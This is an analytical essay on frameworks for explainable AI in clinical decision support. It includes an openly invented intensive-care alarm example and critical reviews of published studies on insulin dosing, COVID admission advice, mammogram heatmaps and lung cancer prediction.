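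Gigiu illustrates the method with a simulated sepsis alarm. SHAP attributed much of the alarm's output to age and white blood cell count but little to lactate and breathing rate. The alarm might therefore miss patients with unusual symptoms, so the developers would log this as a hazard and then retrain the model.

The hazard is worth investigating, but the SHAP values alone don't establish it. Lactate could get a small share because a correlated input carries the same information. The developers would also need to check whether the alarm misses patients with high lactate. Gigiu accepts that explanations can only support other safety evidence, and that nobody has yet tried the framework in a live NHS setting.

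Reporting guidelines govern what researchers publish about an algorithm. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, applies to studies of clinical prediction models, whether they use regression or machine learning. Brankovic and colleagues wrote CLIX-M because they think TRIPOD+AI doesn't fully cover how to evaluate and use explanations. DECIDE-AI covers early clinical evaluations of decision support, including usability, fit with the clinical workflow and early signs of safety problems. Bakumenko and colleagues recommend completing the design work before starting such an evaluation.

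These guidelines help readers judge a study, but they don't make its results good. Researchers could report every required detail about an explanation that misleads doctors.

### One alarm, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants an alarm for surgical patients who may need intensive care within 12 hours. This example and its results are invented.

The team first writes a statement of purpose. The explanation must help a doctor decide within two minutes whether to see the patient, and help developers find faults. The alarm will stay silent for patients already on their way to intensive care. This statement completes item 1 of CLIX-M and would fill the "context of use" section of an explainability card.

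Next, the team compares an additive model (AUC 0.83) with boosted trees (AUC 0.85). It chooses the trees and adds SHAP. The model documentation records the reason for this choice, the patients in the training data, the calibration results and what the alarm does when a lactate result is missing. The frameworks allow the team to choose the trees, although Rudin would probably want stronger reasons for giving up a readable model.

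Ten clinicians then rate the explanations of past alarms. The table shows how many chose one of the two favourable ratings for each of three prominent inputs.

| Input | Relevant | Coherent | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising breathing rate | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Long hospital stay | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Many recent blood pressure readings | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The rating sheets go into the risk management file. The last row puzzles the clinicians because they expect the blood pressure itself to matter, not how often a nurse measured it.

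To check consistency, the team changes each patient's heart rate by one beat and confirms that the explanations barely change. It also retrains the model 20 times on resampled data. The number of readings is among the three most important inputs in 19 of the 20 models. Breathing rate and oxygen flow often swap ranks, but Brankovic and colleagues point out that such inputs can reflect the same breathing problem. The team therefore reports them as a group. It records these results on the card.

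For the fidelity check, the team takes 200 past alarms, sets the number of readings to the ward's usual value and runs the model again. The average predicted risk falls from 34% to 20%. Doing the same with breathing rate lowers it only to 28%. SHAP's high ranking of the number of readings was therefore correct, and the fault is in the model. Nurses take more readings when they are worried, so the alarm partly reflects their concern. It might not go off for a patient nobody has been watching, even though the hospital needs it most for such patients.

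The team records the fidelity result in the card and the danger in the hazard log. It then removes the input, retrains the model and repeats the earlier checks. The AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.82 because nurses' concern did predict who would go to intensive care, but the alarm is now more useful to the hospital. The team should also compare the retrained model with the additive model again, since the trees' small advantage may have come from the removed input.

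For the user test, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends comparing three displays: the prediction alone, the prediction with an explanation, and the prediction with an explanation and its uncertainty. Researchers should also record when clinicians overrule the AI and when they follow its incorrect advice. The team divides 60 doctors between the displays and includes false alarms among the cases. If doctors dismiss half of the false alarms when they see the prediction alone but only a third when they also see the explanation, the hospital can't list the explanation as a safeguard, even if the doctors find it clear. The team puts these results in the clinical evaluation report, then runs a small study on the wards and reports it according to DECIDE-AI. The safety case brings the evidence together.

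After release, the software stores every input, prediction, explanation and outcome, along with each decision to overrule the alarm. The team reports each month on calibration and on which inputs contribute most. In winter, more patients have chest infections, so the average SHAP value for breathing rate rises although the model hasn't changed. A shift in the explanations is therefore a reason to check the alarm's performance, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

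### When a faithful explanation should look wrong

Clinicians gave poor ratings to the explanation that revealed the fault in this alarm. Suppose the team had also tried another explanation method, which ranked breathing rate first and left out the number of readings. Clinicians would have preferred that explanation, although it was wrong about the model.

If the team had followed the order that Lago and colleagues propose, it might have discarded SHAP for low plausibility before testing its fidelity. The misleading method would have gone on to the fidelity test and might have passed if the pass mark was lenient. No item in CLIX-M would have caught the error. In Gigiu's framework, the explanation's agreement with clinical reasoning would have counted as evidence that the alarm was valid.

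Testing fidelity first avoids this. Once developers have good evidence that an explanation is faithful, they can treat its plausibility as information about the model.

| | Clinicians find it plausible | Clinicians find it implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The model seems to use sensible inputs | Investigate the model |
| Unfaithful | Reject it, because it will mislead users | Reject it |

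Investigating the model won't always reveal a fault. In Zurich, a physician noticed that the tool kept relying on creatinine, a blood marker with no published link to the condition. The physician found this hard to trust but realised that the hospital would have discovered a new biomarker if the tool was right. Developers would need data from other patients to tell a discovery from a chance correlation.

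Clinicians' ratings are still useful for deciding what to put on the screen. Brankovic and colleagues accept that the clinical attributes may not matter if the only aim is to find faults, so a team can give doctors one explanation and developers a fuller one. But they recommend that dashboards display only highly relevant, actionable inputs, with others as optional context at most. In the original alarm, this would have hidden the number of readings, the most influential input. Doctors would have seen a sensible list and had no reason to doubt it, which is the kind of misplaced trust Bergomi and colleagues warn about. A display that leaves out a major input should at least show how much of the risk comes from unlisted inputs.

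Consistency can also conflict with fidelity, because equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. If a team chooses the explanation method whose results vary least across retrained models, that method might be wrong about some of those models.

Matching clinicians' expectations can also delay alerts. Bienefeld and colleagues cite a sepsis system whose alerts had to be delayed until patients showed symptoms, because clinicians didn't trust earlier ones. The delay made the alerts easier to believe but lost some of the early warning they were meant to give.

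## Have the frameworks produced algorithms that can be understood and checked?

A team can follow every step of a framework and still give doctors a misleading explanation. To judge a framework, we have to look at the algorithms and explanations that came out of it. The evidence can reach four levels, each harder to obtain than the last:

1. The developers followed the framework's steps.
2. The explanations passed tests, such as tests of fidelity.
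3. Clinicians understood the algorithm and caught its errors.
4. The results were better than those of comparable projects that didn't use the framework.

### Following the steps

Rotbei, Matías Soler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, applied the CLIX-M checklist to their own work. They used the records of 1,415 people with diabetes who came to the emergency departments of 11 Spanish hospitals with blood sugar that was too high or too low. They trained eight types of model to predict which it was, using inputs such as age, body temperature and blood counts, but not the blood sugar reading itself. They then explained the models with SHAP, a simplified decision tree and several other methods, and concluded that their work met CLIX-M's standards.

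The best models were right for 74% of patients. But 897 of the 1,215 patients in this part of the study had low blood sugar, so predicting "low" for everyone would also have been right for 74%. One of the eight models did predict "low" for every patient. When the team kept only the five most important inputs, the best accuracy was 70%, which again equals the proportion of patients with low blood sugar in that analysis. Some models had learned a little more. Gradient boosting, for example, found 44% of the high cases. Rotbei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their models with a simple rule. A finger-prick test would also show within seconds whether a patient's blood sugar is low or high.

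The developers judged their own compliance with CLIX-M. They mention a structured review by practising clinicians, but not how many took part or what ratings they gave, although developers following CLIX-M are supposed to report how the ratings were distributed. The team also looked to earlier research to support its models' link between high platelet counts and low blood sugar. The research it cites links platelet activity to both high and low blood sugar, so it would have supported the opposite pattern just as easily and provides little evidence that the link is right.

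An outside assessor might have noticed other problems. The simplified tree splits patients at a body temperature of 36 °C, and the paper describes temperatures above this as a fever. Normal body temperature is about 37 °C. The software coded missing values as −1, so the tree groups patients with no recorded temperature with those below 36 °C. The team also used different tree-based models for different explanation methods, so the explanations don't all describe the same model.

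Rotbei and colleagues report that they followed the TRIPOD guidelines for prediction studies, but they didn't check whether the predicted risks matched the observed rates. A paper that cites a guideline may still lack results a hospital would need.

### Testing the explanations

Jin and colleagues tested 16 common heatmap methods against their own 2023 guidelines for medical images. All 16 failed on truthfulness (fidelity) and informative plausibility. An explanation has informative plausibility if it looks more sensible when the model is right than when it is wrong, which helps a doctor spot mistakes.

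The heatmaps did poorly, but the result supports the guidelines, because a framework can succeed by rejecting an explanation. A false explanation may do more harm than none. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading medical images did worse when the software was deliberately set to mark the wrong places. A developer whose heatmap fails can try another method, switch to a readable model, or show the prediction without an explanation but with clear information on how well the model performs.

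However, a framework that rejected every explanation would also have rejected all 16 heatmaps. To rule this out, researchers could check whether the framework accepts an explanation they know to be correct. MedicalPatchNet's exact map of patch scores would be a good candidate, although a strict plausibility test might well reject it because the map often disagrees with radiologists' outlines.

Lago and colleagues demonstrated their framework on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were synthetic, they knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the X-ray dose without exposing anyone to radiation. They had trained a network on lesions with a radius of 7 mm in fatty breast tissue, and it detected those lesions perfectly. Here they used lesions with a radius of 5 mm so that the network would make some mistakes.

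They compared two heatmap methods. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network one at a time and measures how much the output changes, much as occlusion does with parts of an image. Eigen CAM identifies the main patterns in the network's feature maps.

When the researchers changed the dose or rotated the image, the heatmaps shifted noticeably, although the network's accuracy remained stable. A change in the X-ray settings might therefore give a radiologist a different explanation of the same finding. One rotation was 50 degrees, far more than a patient would normally move, so part of the test was unusually harsh.

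Ablation CAM's heatmaps matched the lesions significantly better than Eigen CAM's. They also seemed more faithful, because removing the region that Ablation CAM had marked most strongly changed the network's decisions, while removing Eigen CAM's region had little effect on accuracy. The team also randomised layers of the network. Randomisation lowers accuracy whichever heatmap method developers use, so that drop is not evidence that a heatmap is faithful. Developers have to compare the heatmaps from before and after randomisation.

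A developer choosing between these two methods would pick Ablation CAM and skip testing Eigen CAM with radiologists. But the demonstration had no pass marks, so the developer still wouldn't know whether Ablation CAM is good enough to show to anyone. Its usefulness is also still unknown because no clinicians took part.

### An insulin system with medical rules in its explanations

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends insulin doses, with explanations, for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Experts reviewed the explanations over many rounds, and the explanations were then tested with clinicians. A neural network calculates each dose from the patient's recent blood sugar readings, earlier doses, other drugs and test results. Its average error was 1.0 unit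 of insulin on 1,275 patients at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai and 1.1 units on 292 patients at two other hospitals.

To explain a dose, the software uses a relative of SHAP that gives shares to pairs of inputs as well as to single ones. Like Kernel SHAP, it fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered versions of the patient. Three experts examined the explanations and pointed out items that made no medical sense. The engineers turned these objections into constraints, and the experts then reviewed the new explanations. The software now looks for the explanation that minimises

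error of the fit + Σ λₖ × penaltyₖ

Each penalty grows when the explanation breaks one of the medical rules, and λₖ sets how much that rule counts.

These rules changed the explanation of one patient's recommended insulin dose. The day before, staff had cut his dose before lunch from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. A smaller dose followed by higher blood sugar is a reason to give more insulin, but in the original explanation this combination lowered the recommended dose. After the team added a rule about such combinations, the explanation showed it raising the dose.

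The rules changed only the explanation, not the network or its recommended dose. If the original explanation was a poor approximation of the network, the rule may have corrected it. But if the network actually lowered the dose in response to the rise in blood sugar, the rule hid a dangerous fault from the doctor. The formula allows this because a smaller penalty can offset a worse fit to the network. The team could have found out which was true by changing the blood sugar reading and running the network again.

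Three endocrinologists compared the original and final explanations of 40 cases without knowing which was which.

| Items in the explanation with | Original | Final |
|---|---|---|
| A medically relevant input | 89.8% | 95.0% |
| The right direction of effect as well | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| The right size of effect as well | 52.5% | 74.3% |

The endocrinologists judged correctness using medical guidance and their own expertise, so these figures measure plausibility. We would expect the constraints to raise these figures, because they came from the same kind of knowledge. He and colleagues also shuffled the network's inputs to see which mattered overall, and found that earlier insulin doses were influential, which agrees with the explanations. This test measures only overall influence, so it can't show whether a rule has reversed the effect of a reading for one patient.

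Eight clinicians then used patient records to choose doses for 40 patients. They did this once without a recommendation, once with the recommended dose, and once with the dose and its explanation, with at least a week between rounds. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

| | Alone | With recommended dose | With dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
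| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The recommended dose reduced the clinicians' error by 0.13 units, and the explanation reduced it by a further 0.12. The improvement from working alone to having both was statistically significant, but the improvement from adding the explanation to the dose was not. He and colleagues conclude that the dose alone contributed little and suggest that explanations may sometimes be indispensable, which these figures don't support. The explanation always came last, when the clinicians were seeing the same patients for the third time, so practice may account for some of the further reduction.

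Both junior and senior clinicians became more confident, but only the four junior clinicians became significantly more accurate.

The team also tested deliberately faulty explanations in ten cases without telling the clinicians. To create these explanations, it randomly shuffled the inputs and their contributions, and experts checked that the results made no medical sense. The benefit the clinicians had gained from the system shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially among junior clinicians.

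This is a useful warning that clinicians don't simply ignore a bad explanation. But the benefit score combines accuracy with confidence, so it could have counted it as harm when a doctor noticed that an explanation was nonsense and, with good reason, felt less confident.

The team would have needed to pair wrong doses with faithful explanations to find out whether the explanations help clinicians catch errors. It would also have needed to give some clinicians the original explanations, without the medical rules, to find out whether the rules improved decisions.

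Zhongshan Hospital has used the system since December 2022. Doctors see the recommended dose and can click to view the ten most important items of the explanation. He et al. don't report how often doctors open the explanation, how often they override the recommendation, or how their patients fare.

### Catching wrong advice

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) propose a framework for judging explanations by their effect on clinical work, such as whether users understand the model, trust it too much or take longer to decide. They applied it to CORONET, a tool that helps staff decide whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19, and included wrong advice in the test. CORONET is a forest of more than 100 decision trees that scores patients from 0 to 3 and recommends admission for scores above 1.

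The participants were 23 health professionals, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists. They made decisions about five invented patients using only the score and recommendation, then about five more with an explanation as well. The explanation consisted of SHAP bars and a plot of earlier patients, coloured by outcome, with the current patient placed among them. The plot included some of CORONET's mistakes, such as patients with low scores who had died.

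In each set of five patients, CORONET wrongly recommended sending one home. Both patients needed admission because of their cancer treatment, which CORONET doesn't consider. Of the 23 participants, 15 followed the wrong advice without an explanation and 11 did with one. The explanation may have helped, but the two patients were different and participants always saw the case with the explanation later.

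SHAP bars could hardly have revealed this error, because they show only the inputs that the model used, and the model does not consider this complication of chemotherapy. A short warning that CORONET considers only the severity of COVID-19 would have addressed the problem directly.

The explanations had no significant effect on satisfaction, trust or understanding. When asked whether they understood why the tool made wrong recommendations, 13 of the 23 participants reported no change and 4 said they understood less. With the explanation, about a quarter found the tool more helpful for making safe decisions, and just as many found it less helpful.

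The median time per patient suggests how participants used the explanations.

| | Agreed with CORONET | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Score and explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

Participants who agreed with the tool decided faster when they had an explanation, and Wysocki and colleagues suspect that it reassured them about what they already believed. They may also have become quicker with practice. Those who disagreed seemed to take longer with an explanation, perhaps because they thought harder, but this difference was not statistically significant. Many participants also rushed, and nine finished the questionnaire in under 15 minutes when it was meant to take about 30.

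### Listening to oncologists think aloud

Most user tests measure what clinicians decide, not what they think an explanation means. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* (Anjara, Janik and colleagues, 2023), ten oncologists at a hospital in Madrid said what they were thinking as they looked at a system that predicts whether lung cancer will return. The researchers asked no leading questions, so that the oncologists would say what occurred to them.

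The system had learned from patients with early-stage lung cancer and was right for 68% of 200 test patients. It explained each prediction by showing a few past patients who had influenced it most. Seven of the ten oncologists found the explanation confusing or misleading. Some thought the system had compared their patient with only the two or three people shown, when it had learned from more than a thousand. One rejected a prediction because the patient shown had received a different type of surgery.

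Two oncologists had worked with the developers from the start, meeting and emailing for months to list what the system should include. Anjara and colleagues report that the think-aloud sessions, which lasted less than 20 minutes each, produced more useful information than those months of discussion. The oncologists wanted to know how many patients the system had learned from and how accurate it was. They also wanted to enter a different treatment and see how the risk changed. The earlier discussions had never produced a firm requirement for how to show the system's accuracy.

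This project would have complied with a framework that only requires developers to involve clinicians, even before anyone discovered the confusion. Such a framework should also require developers to watch clinicians use a prototype, which takes few resources but can't replace a test of their decisions. The oncologists also may not have voiced all their thoughts, since most were speaking a second language and all worked in the same department.

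Four of the ten found the system useful as it was, and three would have recommended it to a colleague. The project still added explanations based on past patients to a research tool for the hospital's clinicians, along with SHAP explanations of a second model. It may have improved the explanations based on past patients first, but a framework can protect clinicians from a confusing explanation only if someone has the authority to stop its release.

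### The wider record

These projects are unusual because they tested their explanations at all. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) reviews 62 studies of explainable decision support from 2018 to 2025 and describes an absence of research on fidelity, clinicians' trust or usability in real-world settings. Some researchers have tested explanations in working hospitals, as in the study of emergency physicians who read chest X-rays for COVID-19, so "absence" is too strong. But the gap is probably real, since Abbas and colleagues had already removed the weakest studies.

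They scored each study on ten points and excluded any that scored below five. Testing the explanation's fidelity earned one point, and involving clinicians or other users earned another. A study could therefore do neither and still score eight out of ten, as long as it described its data, model and methods well. Any checklist that adds up its items has the same problem, because good documentation can make up for an untested explanation.

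*Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* (Hafeez, Memon and colleagues, 2025) summarises 47 studies on brain scans and finds that developers paid more attention to accuracy than to whether the explanations were authentic or useful. Few datasets include a correct explanation, such as an expert's account of which findings should count, so developers often have nothing to test an algorithm's explanation against. Most of the explanations were heatmaps. Hafeez and colleagues also collected the opinions of seven medical experts, and they conclude that heatmaps may not be enough to win doctors' trust and that doctors would need something closer to the explanation a professor would give. They took their studies from the first ten pages of search results, so the review may not represent the whole field.

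### Compared with ordinary development

The table shows the highest level of evidence in each project.

| Project | Highest level of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rotbei and colleagues, blood sugar | Steps followed | The developers judged their own compliance |
| Jin and colleagues, 16 heatmap methods | Explanations tested | All failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility |
| Lago and colleagues, mammograms | Explanations tested | One method did better than the other, with no pass mark |
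| He and colleagues, insulin | Tested with users | No significant gain in accuracy from adding the explanation |
| Wysocki and colleagues, CORONET | Tested with users | About half or more followed the wrong advice |
| Anjara and colleagues, lung cancer | Tested with users | Seven of ten found the explanation confusing or misleading |

None of these projects compares an algorithm built with a framework to one that a similar team built without it. The insulin study comes closest, because it compares explanations before and after the experts' rules. But both versions came from the same team, which was trying to improve the explanations in any case.

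Comparing finished projects wouldn't answer the question either, because teams that choose to follow a framework are probably more careful and better funded than those that don't. Their algorithms might be better even if the framework contributed nothing. Good algorithms have also been developed without these frameworks. The 2HELPS2B seizure score, for example, is older than both CLIX-M and the FDA scientists' framework.

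A fair comparison would give the same patient data to perhaps 20 teams and randomly assign half of them to use a framework. The organisers could hide a known shortcut in the data, such as a scanner setting that correlates with the diagnosis, and count how many teams in each group found it. Clinicians who didn't know which group an algorithm came from would then use it on a set of cases, in some of which its advice was wrong. If teams with the framework found the shortcut more often, and clinicians using their algorithms rejected more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the good advice, the improvement could be attributed to the framework.

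Such a study would be expensive, but researchers could start with a smaller one on assessment alone. They could give two groups of assessors the same set of explanations, some faithful and some deliberately false, and ask only one group to use the framework. They could then compare how many false explanations and how many faithful ones each group rejected.
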